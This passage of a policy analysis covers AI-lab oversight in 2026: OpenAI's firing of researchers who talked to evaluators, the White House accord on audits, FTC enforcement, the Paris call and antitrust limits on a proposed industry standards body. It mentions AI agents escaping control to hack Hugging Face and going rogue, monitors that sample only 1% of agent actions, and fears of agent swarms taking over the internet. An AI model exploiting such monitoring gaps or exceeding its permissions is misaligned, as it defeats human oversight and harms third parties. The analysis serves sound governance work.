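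A precise explanation would reduce this effect. If OpenAI showed that the three had sent model designs to an outsider, a colleague who only wanted to tell METR about a failed test would have less to fear. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish a personnel file, but it doesn't explain why the researchers, by their own account, have no written explanation.

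The company's history may add to the fear. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Staff can still report internally, but that may not be enough. Months before the Hugging Face hack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cited The New York Times. If the account is accurate, the employees reported through a channel the law can protect and still failed to prevent the problem.

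### OpenAI's case for confidentiality

OpenAI says it cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust". This concern is reasonable, because a developer that expects its designs to reach the press after each evaluator's visit will allow fewer visits, and the public will learn less. Anthropic shares the concern and makes an exception for model architectures, citing the high risk of leaks. Bullock also thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to private safety groups.

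This is a good argument for keeping particular secrets, but it holds only if employees know which secrets those are and how they may talk about everything else. Korbak also wants clear rules for contact with auditors. A company can forbid staff to share model designs and require them to use an approved app without leaving them to guess whether they could be fired for an ordinary conversation with an evaluator.

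Evaluators can also have confidentiality obligations. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak, and METR has since hired him. Redwood and METR both say they take confidentiality seriously.

OpenAI also kept working with METR, although Balesni and Korbak had feared that the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to end that relationship. In November, OpenAI named METR and three other organisations as its first "embedded assessors".

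### Inquiries and new rules for evaluators

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked him to say by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, why it was a firing offence, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. No reply from OpenAI appears to have become public by early December, and none of the three appears to have sued.

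California's Attorney General sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in the week of the dismissals and sued the company in mid-November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the lawsuit as concerning the Hugging Face hack and other cases of lost control, not the dismissals. The lawsuit may still matter to current staff, because employees who report to the Attorney General are protected, unlike those who report to METR.

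The main change at OpenAI came on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company will let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire use some of the resources its own researchers have, such as source code, training data and monitoring records. OpenAI says this supports its commitments under the White House accord.

The four organizations have much less access than an employee does. METR's first assessment covers one large training run. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, the work most relevant to detecting a breach.

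Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

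If an engineer who is not on the approved list contacted Apollo to report that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to tell OpenAI about the contact, so the engineer could not report in confidence. An approved engineer could talk to Apollo, but Apollo could publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo verified it independently, perhaps by finding a gap in the monitoring records.

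Apollo did secure some useful rights. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the pilot.

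### Ways to protect contact with evaluators

The simplest improvement is a written mandate for every employee who works with an evaluator. It would name the evaluator, the subjects the employee can discuss, the information that is off limits and the approved channels. If Korbak had been given one, he and OpenAI could have compared his conduct with it. The mandate should also protect employees who make honest mistakes, since people who regularly answer an evaluator's questions will sometimes say too much.

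A company can write the mandate as a list of what staff may share and whom the evaluator may talk to, or it can let staff share everything except listed secrets. Anthropic's instructions for METR take the second approach, which is better for detecting breaches. A company that must approve each topic and person can steer evaluators away from a problem, and it may not know about the problem an engineer wants to report.

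Staff also need a direct route to the board. OpenAI's policy lets reviewers pass a safety concern to a board committee, but doesn't give the employee who raised it the right to do so. The board's Safety and Security Committee has twice formally requested delays to models, according to trial testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), so a report to it could have real consequences. But Not For Private Gain also sees warning signs that OpenAI's nonprofit parent is not supervising the company independently enough. Balesni was dismissed even though he had already discussed his proposal with a board member.

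The right to report should therefore come with a check on dismissals. Before firing anyone who works with an evaluator, the company could be required to give that person written reasons and have someone outside the management chain review them. It could also tell the evaluator that its contact is leaving and let the evaluator speak to that person. In an urgent case, the company could suspend the employee's access to sensitive systems during the review to prevent a suspected leaker from doing further harm.

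These would all be company rules, which an employee might be unable to enforce in court. Legislators could go further by adding evaluators to the list of protected recipients. The law could protect only reports about a suspected breach or serious danger, made under a duty of confidentiality to an evaluator the company has appointed. The company's objection to such a report would be much weaker, because it would already have chosen to trust that evaluator with sensitive information. Protecting disclosures to any group that calls itself a safety organisation would invite the leaks that OpenAI fears.

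## The White House accord of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a joint commitment at the White House two days before the company fired the three researchers. The commitment included outside checks on OpenAI's safety controls. The one-page document of 29 September 2026 is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using the Trump administration's new name for AI. The other company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. President Trump also signed it.

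The industry drafted the text quickly. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg discussed AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles that the main developers could accept, and sent other executives a draft.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were among the guests at the White House who didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord therefore leaves out two large American developers, both of which have safety frameworks for their own models.

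### Four layers of checks

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the central part of the accord almost in full. Each company is to have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
2. an internal team with the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
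3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company acts on them

The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and public companies already use similar arrangements. The board committee is useful because bad news can reach it without going through the managers who want to release a model on time.

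The weak point is the standard the auditor applies. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company sets its monitor to review 1% of what its AI agents do, and the monitor does so, the control is operating as intended, even though an agent could attack somebody's servers in the other 99%. Auditors of financial controls normally check whether a control is well designed as well as whether it runs, but the accord doesn't clearly require them to check the design.

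One part of the first layer is stricter, requiring controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read literally, this means that a single escape like the one that reached Hugging Face would show that the controls had failed, however the company had designed them. After a failure, the four layers require the company to fix the problem, but not to withhold the model or stop training it.

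### "Should" and "committed"

Most of the accord describes what companies "should" do, which is why Eastland (2026) treats the four layers as a suggestion in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Near the end, however, the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

The two words probably apply to different companies. The "should" sentences concern every company that builds frontier models, including those that didn't sign, while the later sentence concerns the six that did. A company that wanted to do less could rely on "should" to argue that the accord only describes good practice. But the signatories also call the controls and audits critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies", which suggests they don't consider them optional.

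This makes the accord a promise without legal force. Trump called it "morally" binding. Johnson called it a statement of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations", according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

### What the accord leaves out

The accord contains no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it and doesn't require companies to publish audit results, according to an analysis in The National Law Review. It also sets no qualifications for auditors. The accord appears to have no precedence rule and no protection for people who report a breach, since neither that analysis nor the long quotations in the press mention them.

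These gaps would affect careful and careless companies differently. Suppose company A promises in its own framework to allow six weeks of outside testing before each release and to publish the results, while company B promises neither in its framework.

Without a precedence rule, A could cut its testing to two weeks and still comply with the accord. But it would struggle to claim that the accord had replaced its six-week testing period, because the accord doesn't set one. The signatories also wrote that every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely", which suggests that each company's framework still applies. For B, the accord adds an auditor and a board committee, which could be real changes, but B can still choose weak controls for the auditor to check.

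Because the companies have no duty to publish, B benefits at A's expense. Both can advertise that an independent auditor has examined their controls, but customers can't tell a demanding audit from an easy one. A therefore gets little credit for its extra work and has less reason to keep paying for it.

The lack of a common auditor makes the comparison harder still. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Each company would choose and pay its own auditor, so company A could hire an evaluator that spends months with its source code, while company B hires a firm that reads documents for a week.

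Musk described the deal as "grading each other's homework" (The Korea Times, *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate*, 2026). That description doesn't fit the four layers, since the third requires an outside auditor rather than a rival. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which a proposed standards body would do more formally.

An employee of either company who saw a breach of the accord could report it to the internal team, the auditor or the board committee. In California, whether the employee has any protection could depend on which one they chose. Members of the internal team probably have the authority to investigate and fix problems, so SB 53 could cover a safety employee who warned them of a catastrophic danger. The board committee would probably also qualify as a recipient, but the external auditor probably would not, for the same reason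 that METR probably did not in the OpenAI dispute.

A report made to the right person is still protected only if it concerns a covered subject. Failing to hire an auditor breaks the accord, but it isn't necessarily illegal or a specific danger to the public. At a company like A, a broad whistleblowing policy might cover the report. At xAI, whose policy covers only breaches of law, an employee who reported the failure might have no protection.

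The lack of a penalty matters more for B than for A. A may break California law if it breaks its testing promise, provided that the promise is in the framework it uses for legal compliance, while B may lose only goodwill if it fails to hire an auditor. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but didn't explain what powers it would have.

### The December deadlines

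The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The White House then published a set of deadlines, quoted in CNA (2026), that listed SpaceX in place of xAI.

| What each company is to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
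| Publish a plan for putting its internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The first four steps are fairly firm, but in the fifth the companies promise only that they "will aim" to hold the meeting, so a company whose committee first met in March could say that it had tried.

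The order of the steps is also awkward. Each company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards, so the auditor may start work with nothing definite to audit against. The board committee must review compliance about a month after the auditor arrives, probably before there are any findings to read. No deadline requires an audit to be finished, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet all five dates without an outsider having examined any of its models.

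The accord leaves much for each company to define. Each company writes its own "minimum internal standards", and the published terms don't require the six companies' standards to match. Each company also decides which auditor to hire, what the auditor may see, whether an unfavourable finding delays a release, and whether to make the finding public. The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord the auditor assesses whether controls work, but under the December statement the auditor is to "monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models directly.

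OpenAI could say that its four embedded assessors already fill this role, but their work doesn't include checking the company's safety commitments. Anthropic's yearly outside review under its Responsible Scaling Policy looks closer to the third layer, although it doesn't cover every control on every model.

### How the FTC could enforce a voluntary promise

The main way to enforce the accord is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers, even if the promise was voluntary.

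Under a policy that the FTC has followed since 1983, it has to show that:

- the company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead customers
- customers acting reasonably would have understood it in the misleading way
- the matter was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what customers chose or did

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone actually suffered harm.

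Suppose a signatory announces in January that it has hired an external auditor when it hasn't. The claim would be false, and any reasonable customer would take it to mean that an auditor had been hired, so the dispute would be about whether the claim was material. The company could not easily argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of its auditor, since the signatories themselves offered the audits as a reason for customers to trust their products. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes them as writing that the four layers would give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology.

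The FTC would find it harder to build a case on a promise about the future. A company that intended to hire an auditor when it signed in September, and later changed its mind, did not necessarily mislead anyone by signing. The FTC's case would be much stronger if the company stopped following the accord but kept telling customers that it did. The agency has brought many such cases against companies that ignored their own privacy policies.

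Vague wording makes it harder to prove that a claim was false. If a company says it reviews everything its agents do but reviews only 1%, the FTC needs only the company's records. If the company says it has "robust" controls, the FTC must first establish what "robust" means, and the company can produce its own experts to say that 1% is normal in the industry. Courts also excuse some general boasting on the ground that reasonable customers don't rely on it. As under SB 53, precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones. The December deadlines should help, since whether a company has an auditor on 31 December is a plain matter of fact.

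The FTC usually settles such cases with an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids further deception and may require regular outside assessments. The company normally pays no fine for a first deception, but the FTC can seek civil penalties if the company later breaks the order. Facebook accepted an order over privacy in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. An order against an AI developer could make a voluntary audit compulsory, but only after the company had misled people, and the first large penalty might come years later.

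Customers and employees can't sue under the FTC Act. But if a California employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is deceiving customers about its audits and reports it to the FTC, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code should protect the employee. Although the accord is voluntary, the employee would be reporting a suspected breach of federal law. Reporting to the FTC could be the safest way to report a breach of the accord, at least when the company has also made a false claim in public.

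### The investigation disclosed on 30 September

The FTC was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers when the executives signed the accord. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), but had opened it in the summer, so a breach of the accord cannot have been the cause. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major American regulatory action since the reports of AI agents going rogue.

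The investigation covers unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice can be unfair even if the developer broke no promise. The FTC has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. This might cover a badly contained agent that damaged consumers' accounts.

ChannelNews reported in *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* that the FTC was preparing demands for documents and testimony, which work much like subpoenas, and that METR was among the organisations concerned. Such demands could let the FTC compare what a company told its evaluators with what it told the public. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC did not say whether it had found any violations when it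 confirmed the investigation.

The FTC may not press hard. An unnamed senior official said the agency was not telling the companies to stop, and that nothing in the inquiry should keep the United States from winning the race to superintelligence. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of the accord and is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December deadlines. He knows what the companies have promised, but to press them he would have to accuse them of breaking an accord that the administration is promoting.

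### How much the accord changes

Supporters can point out that companies with very different records accepted the same outside check. Meta had refused to sign the EU code, and xAI had failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index in July. The government's position also shifted. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. The president has now endorsed independent assessment in writing.

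Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for standards across the industry. The signatories wrote that it may make sense "to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If Congress proposes compulsory audits, the six companies will find it harder to object to the idea because they have already called such audits critical.

Critics reply that the accord mostly requires what the leading companies had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to using independent evaluators. Five of the six signatories had promised outside red-teaming in the 2023 White House pledge. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU code, which is stronger than the accord and calls for outside tests and reports to the AI Office.

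The critics seem right about Anthropic and OpenAI, and largely right about Google. The accord probably adds more commitments for Meta and Nvidia, which are not on the EU's list. Its most useful addition may be pairing an auditor with a board committee, because testing a model before release doesn't show whether the company's monitoring still works three months later. But whether any of the six companies changes its conduct depends on standards they have yet to write.

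### The Paris call

Six weeks after the White House accord, a different group of companies joined governments in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, dated 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists as signatories the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society organisations. One of the four is SaferAI, whose researchers scored the company frameworks.

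The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, as BetaKit pointed out. xAI and Nvidia are not on the list either. Japan's position is less clear. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists it among the first endorsers, but A Haber does not.

*Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (ABC Color, 2026) reports the French presidency's account of the terms, which covers several subjects that the accord leaves out.

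| Subject | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator assesses each company's controls | Qualified independent experts evaluate the models |
| Publication | No duty | Known risks, plus non-sensitive test results in a public repository |
| Shutting a model down | Not covered | Developers set up a way to do it |
| Board oversight | An independent committee | Stronger internal oversight, with no committee specified |
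| People who report | No protection | Governments plan confidential channels |
| Deadlines | 31 December and 31 January | None announced |
| Penalties | None | None announced |

The public repository could be the most valuable of these. If companies published results in a standard format, outsiders could compare different companies' tests, which the accord doesn't allow. But the French statement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such statements cannot work without regulators to follow up on them.

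Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both texts. Neither text is stricter overall. A company that has an auditor and a board committee but publishes nothing would meet the accord and breach the Paris call. A company that publishes its test results and lets outside experts in but has no board committee would meet the Paris call and breach the accord. A company that signed both can comply with both, so the lack of a rule ranking them causes no immediate conflict.

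A developer could still avoid the harder duty, which is to publish results. Suppose OpenAI's auditor reports in March 2027 that nobody monitored the company's agents for a week. Under the accord, the board committee should see the report and make sure OpenAI fixes the problem. Under the Paris call, OpenAI should publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations, but it could argue that an audit of its monitoring is not an evaluation of a model and keep the report private.

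OpenAI's legal obligations in that case come from outside the accord. The EU's AI Office could ask whether the lapse broke the AI Act, and California's Attorney General could ask whether OpenAI had promised the monitoring in its compliance framework. If OpenAI had told customers that it monitored its agents continuously, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

The Paris call's promise to whistleblowers has a similar limit, because it comes from the governments that signed and the United States did not. Three of the six signatory states are in the EU and already have to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. Most people who could report on Anthropic or OpenAI work in America, and California law does not protect reports to a French or Canadian channel any more clearly than reports to the EU's AI Office.

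## The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the antitrust limits on it

Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that could set common rules for auditors and minimum standards, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to set rules for its members and discipline those who break them. Antitrust law, which protects competition, limits both the rules such a body could make and the penalties it could impose, even when their purpose is safety.

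### From a July proposal to a private plan

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in July 2026. According to Scripps News, the body would test advanced models before release, under government oversight. Industry would fund it, and its staff would include independent experts and open-source representatives. Hassabis wrote that the funding would have to be "substantial" to attract good technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests need (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

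The proposal was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Soon afterwards, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering a similar body for AI, an independent agency that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets.

The three companies were already discussing a joint body when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he wanted a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could misbehave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

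The essay proposes three steps. First, every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

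A standards authority belongs to the second step, but most of the legal difficulty comes from that step's limits on speed, which a testing body doesn't need.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). By 24 September the companies had decided to go ahead without the government, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

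### What the authority would do

The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. It could also turn companies' separate promises into common ones. If one company promises outside testing "where appropriate", another promises two weeks of it and a third promises six, the authority could define what counts as an outside test and how long it must last.

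Certification could stop companies from choosing unqualified auditors, but a qualified auditor may still not be independent. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative. A contract that large gives an auditor a strong reason to keep its client happy. The authority would therefore need rules on auditors' financial ties to clients as well as on their technical skill.

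Nobody has explained how the authority would make a member obey. Stan reports that the companies have not set out its enforcement powers.

The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. None of the three appears to have announced a launch by early December, and online claims that it formally opened in October don't seem to be based on a statement from any of them. An Axios article reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) described a new round of calls for limits on 30 November but did not mention a working authority.

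By then Amodei was asking for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law covering risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on AI that improves itself. Ya Libnan quotes him as saying that the only way to make every company comply is "to mandate it in law". Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact. On 4 December, executives from several developers attended the launch of AI principles at Buckingham Palace, but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that they aren't designed to shape regulation. The authority may still open on schedule, though its founders now seem to doubt that self-regulation would be enough.

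### How FINRA makes brokers obey

FINRA can discipline brokers because a firm it expels loses the right to trade securities for the public. The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every firm in that business to join a registered association of brokers, and FINRA is the only general one.

Most cases never go that far. FINRA can demand documents and testimony, fine a firm, suspend it, or bar an individual from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to repay customers about $12.6 million for failures that included misleading information and system outages. FINRA also publishes most of its disciplinary decisions, so a firm that breaks the rules risks its reputation too.

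The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and it can inspect FINRA and review its penalties. A member that loses before the SEC can go to a federal appeals court. In 2024 one such court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without prior government review.

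If a member of the AI authority skipped a required test, the authority might fine it, and the member might refuse to pay and resign. It could keep selling its models, because no law requires a developer to belong. The authority could sue for the fine if the membership contract provided for one, but few companies would sign a contract that made leaving expensive unless their rivals signed too.

Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades while Madoff ran an enormous fraud, largely through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no authority to regulate. An AI authority that tested models only before release could have a similar gap and miss models that a company uses internally.

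### How nuclear plants police one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's self-regulator, has none of FINRA's formal powers but is still effective. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member.

INPO sends teams of specialists, including staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years, and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it shares them with the heads of the member companies, so an executive whose plant has done badly must face peers who know it.

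Those peers have money at stake. If an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, federal law makes every other operator help pay, up to well over $100 million per reactor. The industry's own insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can raise a plant's costs.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs INPO with its power to close a plant. In 1987 it closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO had been warning the utility about the plant for years, with little effect. Its private criticism had much more effect after the shutdown. Early in 1988 INPO sent the utility a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's president resigned soon afterwards.

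| | FINRA | INPO | Proposed AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies join? | Yes, under federal law | No, but all plant operators belong | No |
| What can it do to a member? | Fine, suspend or expel it | Give it a poor rating, which can raise its insurance costs | Not announced |
| Which public authority stands behind it? | The SEC | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None |
| Does it publish its findings? | Most disciplinary decisions | No | Not announced |

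The AI companies could use contracts to recreate some of the pressure that INPO puts on its members. They might pay into a joint fund that compensates victims of a serious AI accident, with larger payments from companies that do badly on inspections. Each company would then lose money if another was careless. But AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear regulator, which can order a member to stop work, and a member could leave the fund before its payments rose.

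Secret ratings would also be harder to justify for AI. Nuclear operators compete much less directly than AI developers, so they can discuss their problems with less risk. If Google's executives learned from an inspection that Anthropic's next model would be three months late, they could adjust their own plans. An AI authority would need its own staff to hold such information and keep it from the members.

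### What the Frontier Model Forum already does

The industry already has one joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023 to advance safety research, technical tests and shared good practice (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). Amazon and Meta joined later.

The Frontier Model Forum describes its three tasks as identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing science and independent research, and helping organisations share information. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to tell each other about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. For example, if one company finds a way to trick models into giving weapons advice, it can warn the others before someone uses the trick on their models.

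A new authority would overlap with much of the Forum's work. Its main new tasks would be certifying auditors and, if the members agreed, deciding whether a company had met a standard. The Forum publishes advice on good testing, but it doesn't rule that a member's tests were inadequate. If the authority couldn't make such rulings either, the companies might as well give the work to the Forum.

### How antitrust law treats agreements between rivals

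Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides alone to delay a model normally does not violate Section 1, but two companies that agree to the same delay may violate it.

Courts review such agreements in one of two ways. Some kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are so reliably harmful that they are automatically illegal. Courts won't consider the reasons for them, and the government can prosecute the companies criminally. Courts judge most other agreements case by case under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

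A pact to slow AI could fall into the first group. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat it as a limit on output, since the companies would be agreeing to produce less or to improve their products more slowly. The law firm thinks an agreement to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own development schedule, would look very different.

Suppose developers A, B and C are considering three agreements:

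1. Each will run the same biological weapons test before every release and publish the result. Each still decides what to release and when.
2. None will train a model above a certain size before next January.
3. If one of them skips the test, the other two will stop selling it computing power.

The first is the safest. Customers can't easily test a model, so a common test helps them compare products and gives each company a reason to do better. A court would probably review it case by case. It could still fail that review if, say, A and B had designed the test so that only their own models could pass.

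The second agreement removes a form of competition and makes customers wait. The companies could argue that it is part of a wider safety project, but it might still be treated as automatically illegal.

The third could be an illegal boycott. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a heater manufacturer to sue a gas industry association that had refused its heater a seal of approval. Gas companies had then refused to supply homes that used the heater, and the manufacturer alleged that its rivals had influenced the tests. In 1985 the Court held that expelling a company from a joint body isn't automatically illegal unless the body controls something that companies need to compete. So the AI authority could probably withdraw C's certificate after a fair hearing. Cutting off C's computing power would be far riskier, because C can't build models without it.

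Many useful rules fall between the first agreement and the second. For example, a six-week outside test delays every release by up to six weeks. Holland & Knight discuss capability checkpoints, under which a model that reaches a certain level of ability must meet safety conditions before development continues. A court would probably ask whether the delay is longer than the test needs. If evaluators can finish in six weeks and the rule imposes twenty, the other fourteen weeks look like an agreed slowdown.

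### The engineers who said competition was unsafe

The Supreme Court considered a safety argument like Amodei's in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which prevented clients from comparing prices. The society argued that price competition would push engineers to do cheap, careless work, which might make buildings and bridges dangerous to the public.

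The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether cheap engineering was dangerous. A company can defend a restriction by arguing that it improves competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is bad. Congress can change the law if it thinks competition in some field is too dangerous.

This is a serious problem for an agreed slowdown, since Amodei argues in his essay that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" on safety. Even if the companies proved that their race might kill millions of people, a court that followed the 1978 ruling would not weigh that risk against the loss of competition. Society may well want someone to weigh it, but under the ruling that is up to legislators.

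A testing standard would be easier to defend under the ruling, because the Court accepted that professional rules may lawfully regulate and promote competition. Developers could argue that common tests promote competition by letting customers choose the safer model, which is a claim a court can examine. Evidence that customers use the test results would strengthen that argument.

FINRA largely avoids these problems because the SEC approves its rules, and courts have held that securities law shields some SEC-supervised conduct from antitrust suits. Because the AI plan lost federal oversight, the authority has no public body to compel its members and no public approval to protect it from antitrust suits if it tries to compel them itself.

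### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow their progress and that this would reduce what subscribers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

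The subscribers' main evidence is public statements made on a single day. Amodei published the essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis responded in agreement within hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the subscribers date the start of the coordination to July, when leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

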